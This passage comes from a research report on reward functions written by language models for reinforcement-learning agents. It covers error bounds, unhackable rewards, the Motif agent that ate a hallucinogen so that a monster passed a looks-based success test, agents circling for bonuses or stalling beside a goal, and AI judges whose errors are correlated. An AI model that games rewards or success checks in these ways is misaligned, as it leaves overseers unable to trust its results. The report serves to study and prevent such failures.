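Most model-written rewards don't try to use this form. Hounwanou and colleagues note that Eureka and Text2Reward offer no such guarantee. The rewards in Wang and colleagues' experiments leave out the discount correction, and some include penalties for lack of progress. Even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change what it does. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 10 steps away, or 20 if the agent first fetches a key it doesn't need. At γ = 0.99, the short route is worth about 0.90 and the long one about 0.82. A bonus of 0.2 for the key, collected on the fifth step, raises the long route's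 value to about 1.01, more than the short route's.

Ng and colleagues proved that bonuses of any other form may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In a particular environment, though, such a bonus can leave the best policy unchanged and speed up learning, as the hand-written bonuses in DoorKey did.

### How much a small error can cost

Suppose the written reward is never wrong by more than ε at any step. The total for any policy is then wrong by at most

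ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

The written reward may overrate one policy by up to ε/(1 − γ) and underrate the policy that is best under the intended reward by the same amount. An agent that picks the policy with the highest written reward can therefore lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) of the intended reward. This is a standard bound in reinforcement learning.

With a reward error of at most ε = 0.01 per step and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound on the agent's loss is 2. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, no agent can lose more than 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful here. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the error could be no more than 0.0005 at any step.

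The bound assumes that every error is in the worst direction. If each step's error were +0.01 or −0.01 at random, a policy's total would typically be off by about 0.07, compared with a maximum of 1. But an agent in training repeats whatever earned more reward, including behaviour that the reward overrates, so it doesn't sample errors at random. The circling agent in DoorKey found an error that always had the same sign and that it could trigger repeatedly.

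A large error can also be harmless. The biggest potential in the three-state puzzle changed the rewards by many times their original size without changing the best policy. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless we also know which behaviours the error favours.

### When a higher written reward is always safe

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a strict standard for a safe reward. A written reward is *unhackable* if no policy earns a higher total than another under the written reward but a lower total under the intended one. Any change to the policy that raises its written reward then never lowers its intended reward, whatever path training takes.

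Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a person who values all three equally. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may never clean the kitchen, but no increase in reward makes the person worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the person would prefer.

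Wrong weights can also be safe or unsafe depending on their size. Suppose the reward gives 1 point for each room. If the person values the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, this reward is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the reward is hackable, because the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom than for the kitchen alone, while the person values the kitchen more than the other two together (3 versus 2.5).

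Even the safe examples fail once the robot can act at random. Take the reward for the attic and bedroom, and compare two policies:

| Policy | Written reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the bedroom nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A written reward is hackable if one policy can earn more of it than another while doing worse on the intended reward. If two policies tie on the written reward but differ on the intended one, a slight random change to the better policy can lower its written reward and still leave it better on the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a written reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total. Considering only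 policies that already score well on the written reward doesn't avoid the problem.

The result applies to most of the agents in this report, because they choose actions by probability. It is broader than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes, which applies only when the attributes compete for resources. But it shows only that a harmful exchange exists somewhere among the possible policies, not that training will find it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative.

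### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

A reward model learns its scores from examples, so developers usually know its average error on those examples but not its largest error anywhere. In a 2025 ICML paper, which they summarised on the forum LessWrong, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues asked when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measured a policy's *regret* on a scale from 0 (the best possible policy) to 1 (the worst).

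Their first result sounds reassuring. If the training data include every combination of state and action, a small enough average error does guarantee low regret. But the error may have to be extremely small. Even in the most favourable case, their condition for keeping regret below L allows an average error of at most

L × (share of the data that covers the rarest combination) / √2,

as a fraction of the reward's range. If the rarest combination makes up one in a million examples and L is 0.1, the average error must stay below about 0.00000007. They also show that this limit is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

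A reward model can have a low average error and still favor a harmful policy. Suppose a chatbot's reward model gives harmful answers the lowest score, unless a cat emoji replaces every space, in which case it gives them the highest. If such answers make up one in 10,000 training examples and the reward runs from 0 to 1, the mistake adds only 0.0001 to the average error. A policy that gives only harmful answers with cat emojis can still be the best one under this reward model.

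Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but in the worst case, errors in the reward can still reach the trained model. For any fixed penalty strength, the reward model can overrate a sufficiently rare type of bad answer by enough to outweigh the penalty.

Fluri and colleagues show that such a reward model could exist with a low average error. They don't calculate how likely it is, and they acknowledge that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The result also applies to reward code if the only check is whether the code gives sensible scores to a sample of typical behaviour. Haiku's bonus for stepping forward would look reasonable on recordings of agents walking to the goal, since none of those agents would be walking in circles.

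### Rewards that correlate with the intended one

Because a written reward can't be expected to match the intended reward exactly, some researchers assume only that the two are correlated. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition of reward hacking that Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2025. The definition measures the correlation r between the two rewards on the behavior of a *reference policy*, which is some existing way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if training on the written reward produces a policy that earns less intended reward than the reference policy. This standard is looser than unhackability, which rules out any change of policy that raises the written reward but lowers the intended reward, even slightly.

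The correlation reveals nothing about situations that the reference policy never reaches, where the two rewards can differ by any amount. Liu and colleagues therefore train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst intended reward that would still fit the correlation. For a new policy that stays within the situations the reference policy visits, they prove that the improvement in intended reward is at least

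r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(d − g²).

Here g is the gain in written reward, and d measures how differently the two policies spend their time. Both the improvement and g are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. For example, d is 2 if the new policy concentrates evenly on a third of what the reference policy does, and 10 if it concentrates evenly on an eleventh.

If the written reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the intended reward and rises by one standard deviation, the intended reward must rise by at least 0.46 standard deviations at d = 2. At d = 10, the lower bound is −0.41, so the agent might do worse than the reference policy despite the high correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the lower bound is already negative at d = 2.

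Liu and colleagues designed their method to improve worst-case reward, and they report that it outperformed Laidlaw's on that measure across several environments. The approach suits an agent that already behaves acceptably, such as a chatbot before further training. It helps less with a robot that starts by moving at random, because a useful policy will have to do many things that the random one never does.

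### An agent that hallucinated its goal

A reward from a designer model and a reward from a task's makers can each seem sensible, while their sum leads to behavior that neither was meant to produce. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) found such a case in the dungeon game NetHack. They had Meta's Llama 2 compare pairs of the game's short messages, such as "The door opens," and trained a reward model on its choices. The reward model then scored the messages that an agent encountered. The researchers also reduced the reward each time a message reappeared within a game, which discourages the agent from collecting the same one endlessly.

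An agent trained on the reward alone achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It also behaved more like a human player, surviving longer and killing more monsters. Adding an instruction to Llama 2's prompt usually steered the agent as requested. Compared with a prompt that gave no information about the game, telling Llama 2 to favour gold led the agent to collect 106% more of it, and telling it to favour combat led the agent to kill 150% more monsters. Telling it to favour going deeper increased descents by only 17%.

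In one task, the agent also earned 50 points for finding the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. With the two rewards combined, it succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. The agent had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the monster looked like the oracle. The game's test for success checked only how the nearby character looked, so the agent received the points.

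Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because they think each reward leads to acceptable behaviour on its own. The agent trained only on the task reward never found the trick. But the faulty test in that reward already created an incentive to use it, and an agent skilled enough to survive thousands of turns might have found it without Llama 2's help. Llama 2's reward seems to have given that skill to the agent trained on both rewards.

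Nothing in the experiment suggests that Llama 2 had a mistaken belief about hallucinogens or the oracle, though someone who saw only the finished agent might conclude that it did. When the researchers reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle. An agent also did fairly well, though it succeeded less often, in a version of the task that ruled out success while hallucinating. An agent's failure is therefore weak evidence about what its designer model believes unless researchers also examine the reward and everything combined with it.

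### Whether more capable agents exploit more flaws

In Motif, a more skilled agent exploited an error that a weaker one missed. The classic study of this effect is Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of very different sizes on these rewards, and scored them on the intended reward, which they did not use in training.

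Five of the nine flawed rewards led to worse results on the intended reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew. In one traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most cars were already on the motorway, but it kept the stopped car from continuing its journey.

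The type of flaw seemed to matter, though the numbers are small. Only one of the four rewards with the right terms but wrong weights caused harm as networks grew, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong thing or left something out. The ninth reward, which monitored only part of the road, also caused harm. Training time, another kind of capability, mattered too. In the Atari game, one reward with a wrong weight did no harm as networks grew, but longer training on it first raised the intended reward and then lowered it.

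The harm occurred even though the flawed and intended rewards had a strong positive correlation in most cases, including for fully trained agents. This fits the later work on correlated rewards, since a capable agent can still find exceptions to a correlation that holds across typical behaviour.

More capability also helped in the Atari game where a plane flies over a river. The intended reward was the game score, while another flawed reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks survived much longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, but larger networks generally scored higher on both rewards.

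Wang, Tian and colleagues have since proposed a broader explanation for language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). They argue that a reward reduces many human concerns to one number, so good and bad behaviours can receive the same score. Stronger training then finds the behaviours that earn the score with the least effort. They add that when an AI judge supplies the reward, the signal inherits the judge's blind spots. They present this as a hypothesis that connects findings from many studies, and it still needs direct tests. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known examples of agents exploiting flawed rewards as typically benign, though it lists limits on agents' capability among the proposed safeguards.

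Pan and colleagues also deliberately chose which reward flaws to test, so their five cases out of nine don't show how often a designer model's mistakes become worse with a stronger agent. To measure that, researchers would need to collect rewards from a designer model without selecting for errors, train agents of several sizes on each reward, and score every agent on an intended reward that the designer model was not given.

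## What feedback, review and doubt about the reward can correct

The errors people can find in a reward depend on what they compare it with. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the instruction can expose a reading gap or a coding gap, but not an instruction gap, because the instruction omits whatever the person forgot to mention.

The result also depends on who does the comparing. A designer model that misread an instruction when writing the reward may well misread it the same way when checking the agent. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and a person helps only if they can see the fault.

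### Showing the designer model what the agent does

Eureka gives its language model only numbers as feedback, so a humanoid that throws a package to its destination can look as good as one that pushes it there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, added images. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 as the designer model:

1. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the simulator's code (including the test for success) and a picture of the scene. It splits the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
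2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains an agent on each candidate.
4. GPT-5 receives still images from three attempts by each agent, along with the values of the reward's terms. It scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, gives its reasons and notes any unnatural or unintended behaviour.
5. The candidate with the highest average score goes forward. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then writes new candidates to fix the faults it described.

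The loop runs for five rounds. Eureka ranks its candidates by a measure that people wrote, but RDA ranks them by GPT-5's own scores. GPT-5 also receives the success rate when it revises a reward, but a misreading can still affect both the reward and which candidate is chosen, as with LEARN-Opt.

In a task that required plugging a charger into a socket, an early agent carried the charger to the socket and held it there without pushing it in. GPT-5 concluded that the agent had little reason to go further because it was already earning most of the reward for being close. GPT-5 then added a term that rises from 0.37 to 0.61 as the charger moves from 10 millimetres from its goal to 5 millimetres, the threshold for success. A term with the same weight in the first published reward rose only from 0.82 to 0.90 over that distance.

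In another task, a humanoid had to put both hands behind a box and push it to a target. One agent leaned on the box with its torso instead. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and multiplied the reward for moving the box by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the agent now receives a tenth of that reward.

Both faults look like gaps in the code, since the first published rewards already had terms for inserting the charger and placing the hands. Images are well suited to finding such faults because they can show the designer model, which has the right goal, that the agent isn't meeting it.

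#### Success without following the instruction

Lee and colleagues measured success with the benchmarks' own tests. To measure *alignment* with the instruction, they had another model, GPT-4.1, rate videos of the trained agents from 1 to 5, then rescaled the ratings. The table shows averages for 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench.

| Reward | Robot arm: alignment | Robot arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
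|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, with shaping | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's agents followed the instruction much more closely than Eureka's but succeeded slightly less often. On the package task, RDA's agent was succeeding every time within the first two rounds, when its alignment with the instruction was only 0.30. By the end of the search, its alignment had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. Someone judging only by success would have had no reason to continue the search after the second round.

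Lee and colleagues added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time to find out which mattered, and averaged the results over the charger and package tasks. Starting each round from the best previous agent raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding image analysis raised it to 0.82, and then adding subtasks raised it to 0.84.

The images clearly helped, but only part of the jump from 0.35 to 0.82 came from agents that already completed the task and then learned to do it as instructed. Part also came from agents completing a task they had previously failed. Only RDA plugged in the charger, and if these averages include the package scores above, alignment on that task rose from about 0.34 with Eureka to about 1.00 with RDA, a bigger gain than on the package task.

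#### How far to trust the alignment scores

No person rated the videos. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the grader to reduce bias towards GPT-5's work, but the two models come from the same company and may miss the same flaws. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when one model judged others' answers to multiple-choice questions, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company.

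That bias alone wouldn't explain RDA's lead over Eureka, because Eureka also used GPT-5 in this comparison. But RDA selects the agents that GPT-5 rates highly from images, and GPT-4.1 then scores those agents from images too. If neither model can tell a firm push from a light touch in still frames, RDA could select for behaviour that only looks right and still score highly. People preferred agents from ROOT, a similar system, by only a modest margin, as described earlier in the report.

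The comparison with human-written rewards is weaker still. HumanoidBench has no written instructions for its tasks, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. The people who designed the benchmark's rewards had never seen those instructions, so they can't have been trying to make the robot place its hands as the instructions specify. It is fairer to criticize the human-written rewards for their low success rate.

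The scale is also unclear. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make the lowest possible score 0.2, but they report a score of 0.08. Any sensible rescaling should keep the methods in the same order, but the size of the differences is harder to interpret.

### Averaging several rewards

In their survey, Cao and colleagues proposed combining rewards from several language models so that the models' biases average out. How well this works depends on how similar the models' errors are.

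Suppose n rewards each have a random error with a mean of zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two rewards have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five rewards cuts the error variance from σ² to 0.2σ². If their correlation is ρ = 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.68σ², so the typical error shrinks by about 18%. Averaging more rewards can't bring the variance below 0.6σ².

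Averaging also leaves untouched any error that every reward contains, such as a missing penalty for broken vases.

#### How similarly language models err

Several studies have measured ρ for language models that judge text. Judging text is similar to what a designer model does when it scores an agent directly, but less similar to writing reward code.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels from the RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had models decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In the table, "effective number" is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), the number of independent judges that would reduce the variance as much as the n actual judges do.

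| Judges | Test | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.60 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Five smaller open models, each with two prompts | RewardBench | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Nine models from seven families | Sentence pairs | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |

The three leading models come from different companies, but this made little difference. Across all six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Hard questions could make any group of judges fail together, but the correlation between leading models barely changed when the researchers used the smaller models' errors to adjust for difficulty.

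Kim and colleagues found similar results with more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In the test most relevant to rewards, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the rating errors had a correlation of about 0.65. The researchers used their own ratings as the correct answers, so some of these shared "errors" could be reasonable disagreements with them.

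More accurate models also had more similar errors in that study, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Choosing the best models for an ensemble may therefore leave fewer errors but make the remaining ones harder to average out. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing six leading models with five weaker ones, for an effective number of 3.8. But that group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

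Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the full panel on one dataset and better on two others.

#### Which errors an ensemble can remove

None of these studies measured how similar the errors in reward code are, so ρ = 0.6 is only a rough guide. The value probably depends on the type of error. Haiku's rewards for DoorKey varied greatly from one draft to the next, and keeping the best of three worked well, so coding errors such as an oversized bonus seem fairly independent, even within one model.

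Drafts are more likely to share misreadings, because they all start from the same words and similar training. Using several models helps if they interpret an ambiguous instruction differently, though averaging two interpretations may produce a reward that fits neither. When the models disagree, it is more useful to ask the person what they meant.

### Treating the reward as evidence

An agent normally treats its written reward as the definition of its goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. The agent infers which intended rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one, given the environment the designer had in mind.

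Their method assumes that designers usually choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. If w is the intended reward and w̃ the written one, the probability that the designer writes w̃ is proportional to

exp(β × V(w̃, w)).

Here V(w̃, w) measures how well the behaviour that results from training on the written reward w̃ scores under the intended reward w. The number β represents how well the designer chooses, from picking at random at β = 0 to almost always picking the best option at high values.

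Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended reward after seeing the written one:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × V(w̃, w)) / Z(w).

P(w) is how likely that intended reward was beforehand. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities of the designer's choices add up to 1.

#### Grass and lava

Suppose a designer can include a penalty for walking on grass in a robot's reward or leave it out. In the training environment, the penalty makes the robot walk around a lawn instead of taking a shortcut across it. The detour is worth 2 points more than the shortcut if the designer cares about the grass, and 2 points less if not.

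At β = 1, a designer who minds about grass would leave out the penalty with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, and one who doesn't mind would leave it out with probability 88%. If both kinds of designer were equally likely at first, seeing a reward without the penalty lowers the probability that the designer minds from 50% to 12%.

Now suppose the reward also has no penalty for lava, and the training environment has no lava. A lava penalty would have made no difference there, so a designer who cares about lava is as likely to leave the penalty out as one who doesn't. Unlike the missing grass penalty, the missing lava penalty is therefore not evidence of what the designer cares about, and the chance that lava matters stays at 50%.

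Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where lava appeared only after training. The robot considered a range of rewards its designer might have intended and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It largely avoided lava in the simpler versions, while a robot that took the reward literally often walked into it. The task was much harder when a classifier labelled all terrain as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

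Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious also avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

#### Whether a language model fits the assumptions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. This may be true of a person who writes a reward for their own robot. A language model has only its interpretation of the instruction, so reasoning backwards from the reward it writes would recover that interpretation at best. This could correct mistakes in how the model coded its interpretation, but not a misreading of the instruction.

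The method also assumes that the designer can predict fairly well what behaviour a reward will lead to. Haiku wrote its first rewards without seeing any agent train on them. Its bonus for stepping forward led to circling, and the method would treat this as evidence that the designer wanted circling. A low β would weaken this inference but wouldn't reverse it.

Eureka as a whole fits this assumption better than its language model alone, because its search selects rewards by the behaviour they produce. But it selects for behaviour that raises the fitness score. The running robot that dragged its hip in simulation scored well on speed, so the method would treat the dragging as something the person probably didn't mind.

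Mistakes must also be independent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors by the designer to future work, but a language model with a persistent misconception would produce such errors. The problem grows when an agent combines several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has a designer write a separate reward for each training environment and infers the intended reward from all of them, assuming they are independent given the true reward. In the grass example, one reward without a penalty gives odds of about 7 to 1 that the designer doesn't mind grass, and five independent ones would give 22,000 to 1. If a language model wrote all five after misreading the instruction once, the extra certainty would be unjustified.

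To adapt the method to language models, researchers could give a model many tasks whose intended reward is known, record how the rewards it writes go wrong, and use that record in place of the simple formula with β. The original method also requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features, so researchers would have to extend it to handle model-written code, which often multiplies terms or applies them only under certain conditions.

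### Asking the person

Only the person who gave an instruction can fill a gap in it with much confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to fixing misspecified goals. In the lava example, the designer's answer to a single question would replace the 50% guess, and the robot could stop avoiding every unfamiliar kind of terrain.

When a language model designs the reward, the question has to go to the person who gave the instruction. One way to choose the question is to write several draft rewards and look for where they lead to different behaviour. For the delivery robot described earlier, the system would need to ask about near-misses only if the draft rewards led to different routes.

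This won't find an omission that all the drafts share. A more thorough approach would list what the simulator can measure but the reward ignores, and ask the user about each item. Someone who never thought to mention a dragging hip could still easily say whether they would mind it. The list could be long for a complex robot, though, and it can't include anything the simulator doesn't measure. The designer model also has to turn each answer into code, so it can misread the answer as it can the original instruction.

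### Reading the reward code

A reviewer can find faults in a reward by reading its code, without training an agent. GPT-5's first published reward for pushing the box has 12 terms, and simple arithmetic is enough to find at least two problems.

Reaching the target earns 8 points and ends the attempt. But an agent that holds the box still just outside the target keeps earning about 0.24 points per step: 0.14 for being close, 0.05 for stopping and 0.05 for not rotating the box. With Lee and colleagues' discount factor of 0.98, this adds up to about 12 points over a long attempt. The agent can therefore earn more by never finishing, the same kind of reward flooding as in DoorKey.

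In a published example from an early round, the robot held the box near the target until time ran out. A different candidate reward may have caused this, since the log contains other terms. GPT-5 recorded that the agent hadn't succeeded but selected the subtask about hand contact for revision. Agents from later rounds finished the task.

Another term rewards the robot for standing tall by comparing the height of its pelvis with 1.65 metres, which the simulator's code gives as the robot's standing height. A pelvis one metre above the ground would earn exp(−(0.65/0.2)²), or about 0.00003 of the maximum, so the term is almost useless when the robot is standing normally.

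These faults are easy to explain once found, but people are not especially good at predicting behaviour from a reward. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* by Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience chose between pairs of rewards for a small grid game about finding food and water, and could see 12 example attempts ranked from best to worst. They picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 55% of the participants did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" the result.

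The rewards in that study depended only on whether the agent was hungry or thirsty, so they were far simpler than GPT-5's 12-term reward. But participants had to choose between two complete rewards, which may be harder than spotting a single obvious bug.

### Comparing rewards with people's preferences

The same 11 people did much better when they also received a score for how closely each reward matched the ranking. They chose the better reward 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with both the score and a chart of the differences.

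The score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, compares the order in which a person ranks examples of behaviour with the order of their total rewards. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. Safe shaping bonuses don't change it, provided that the examples being compared start in the same way. Computing it requires no training, whereas an RDA search on one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time.

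Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores higher than a parked car, although most people would rather the car stayed parked. The reward's ranking matches most people's on the other five of the six possible pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

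That example also shows a weakness of the score, which counts all pairs equally. A reward can agree with the person on most comparisons and still encourage a 10% risk of a crash. A reviewer therefore needs to look at the pairs where the reward and the person disagree, as well as the overall score.

Because the coefficient uses the person's preferences directly, it can reveal an instruction gap that no comparison with the instruction would show. However, the 2025 study took its ranking from the game's own performance measure in place of a human expert. The results show that people can use a reliable ranking well, but real reviewers might disagree or miss a fault.

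In a follow-up experiment, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked another 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better video clip in each of 148 pairs, of which the participants saw 15. Every participant could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also received the coefficient.

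Agents trained on the final rewards landed successfully 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The groups were small and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The task was still laborious with the coefficient, as participants changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 without it.

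Neither study used rewards written by a language model, so their success rates don't measure how many of such a model's errors people would catch. The method should still work on these rewards, because it needs only the reward and some ranked examples. The choice of examples matters most. If every clip of DoorKey shows an agent heading for the goal, the bonus for stepping forward will look harmless. To get a wide range of behaviour, Muslimani and colleagues took their examples from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their small game, scores from 12 examples closely matched scores from 1,200, but a humanoid can go wrong in many more ways, so it may need more examples.

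## Whether the alignment problem moves to the designer model

Feedback and review can catch many faults in a written reward. They work less well when the designer model has a wrong idea of what people want and also helps to judge the result. The relocation claim starts from this difficulty. As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. An instruction leaves out much of what the person cares about.
2. The designer model fills the gaps from its own picture of what people want.
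3. The model formed that picture in earlier training, from text and human feedback that are imperfect guides to what people want.
4. The agent's alignment therefore depends on the designer model's alignment, so the problem has moved without being solved.

Concern about specifying goals predates language models that write rewards. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that the program might fit human intentions poorly. DeepMind (2020) attributed reward hacking to badly specified tasks, not to flaws in the learning algorithm. If that is right, whoever designs the reward takes on a large part of the alignment problem, and delegating the design to a language model passes that part to the model.

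### How far each step holds

Few people dispute that instructions are incomplete. The people who asked for a running robot didn't say that it shouldn't drag its hip, and "quickly and safely" doesn't specify how many extra minutes are worth spending to avoid a near-miss.

The designer model may not always fill the gaps from a picture of what people want. GPT-4 added nothing to protect the robot's hip, and Gemini seemed to choose its weights for the public-health calls more because they were round numbers than because they reflected values. A designer model with better values might also have left the hip unprotected or picked the same round numbers.

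Earlier training shapes a designer model's picture of what people want, since reward models built from Gemma and Llama keep some of the differences between those two models. But a model trained on imperfect signals still gets some things right, and may correctly predict that people dislike broken vases. The argument establishes that the picture could contain errors, but not where they are or how large they are.

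The conclusion is also vague about what "depends" means. There is usually a check between the designer model and the finished agent, such as a fitness score, a success test or a person watching videos, and any of these can rule out a reward whatever the model believed. "Alignment" is vague too, because it covers both knowing what people want and acting on it. An agent needs to do both, but a designer model may only need to know what people want and report it accurately.

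### Knowing what people value without caring about it

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a similar point about GPT-4. He was responding to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long argued that alignment is very hard. His argument separates three things that a system might do:

- *understand* human values, perhaps without revealing what it knows
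- *report* them, so that a person can ask how good an outcome is and get a usable answer
- *care* about them, so that it tries to bring good outcomes about

Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least in text, and that people could soon use a later model's answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

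One of his examples comes from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. A person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. A genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out of the building. The wish is like a written reward with missing terms, and adding "alive" would still leave out "unhurt". A model that can report values could rank a safe rescue above a rescue with burns, and both above being thrown out, without caring about the mother.

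If Barnett is right, only part of the alignment problem moves to the designer model. That model has to tell good outcomes from bad ones, which language models do fairly well. The training process still has to get an agent to pursue the good outcomes, as it did when people wrote the rewards.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had never expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what a system prefers. This is a serious objection to optimism about alignment as a whole, but it gives little support to the claim that the problem moves to the designer model. If the difficulty is making a capable agent care about what people approve of, using a designer model neither solves that problem nor moves it.

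Another commenter compared asking GPT-4 what is good with phoning a random number and asking whoever answers. A program that does this is also very short, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the system could use all of the system's information. This reply is fairly convincing for reward design, because GPT-4 can read a simulator's code and write a reward in minutes, and a model acting as judge can score thousands of attempts.

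The reported values may not stay accurate when an agent optimises against them. One commenter, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about our preferences but argued that what matters is whether they would still do so under much more optimisation pressure. The same concern applies to a reward, because Barnett's evidence comes from questions that people think to ask, while an agent in training searches for whatever scores highly, including outcomes that nobody thought to ask about. A value function that matches human judgement on ordinary outcomes can still overrate a rare bad one, like the reward model earlier in the report that gave high scores to harmful answers full of cat emojis.

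### Getting the knowledge into the reward

Stuart Armstrong has argued that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour without extra assumptions, which he calls *normative assumptions*. For example, a chess player who makes a weak move might be trying to win but playing badly, or might be losing on purpose. In a later paper, *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong proposes that language models can supply these assumptions because they have learned from a great deal of human writing about motives.

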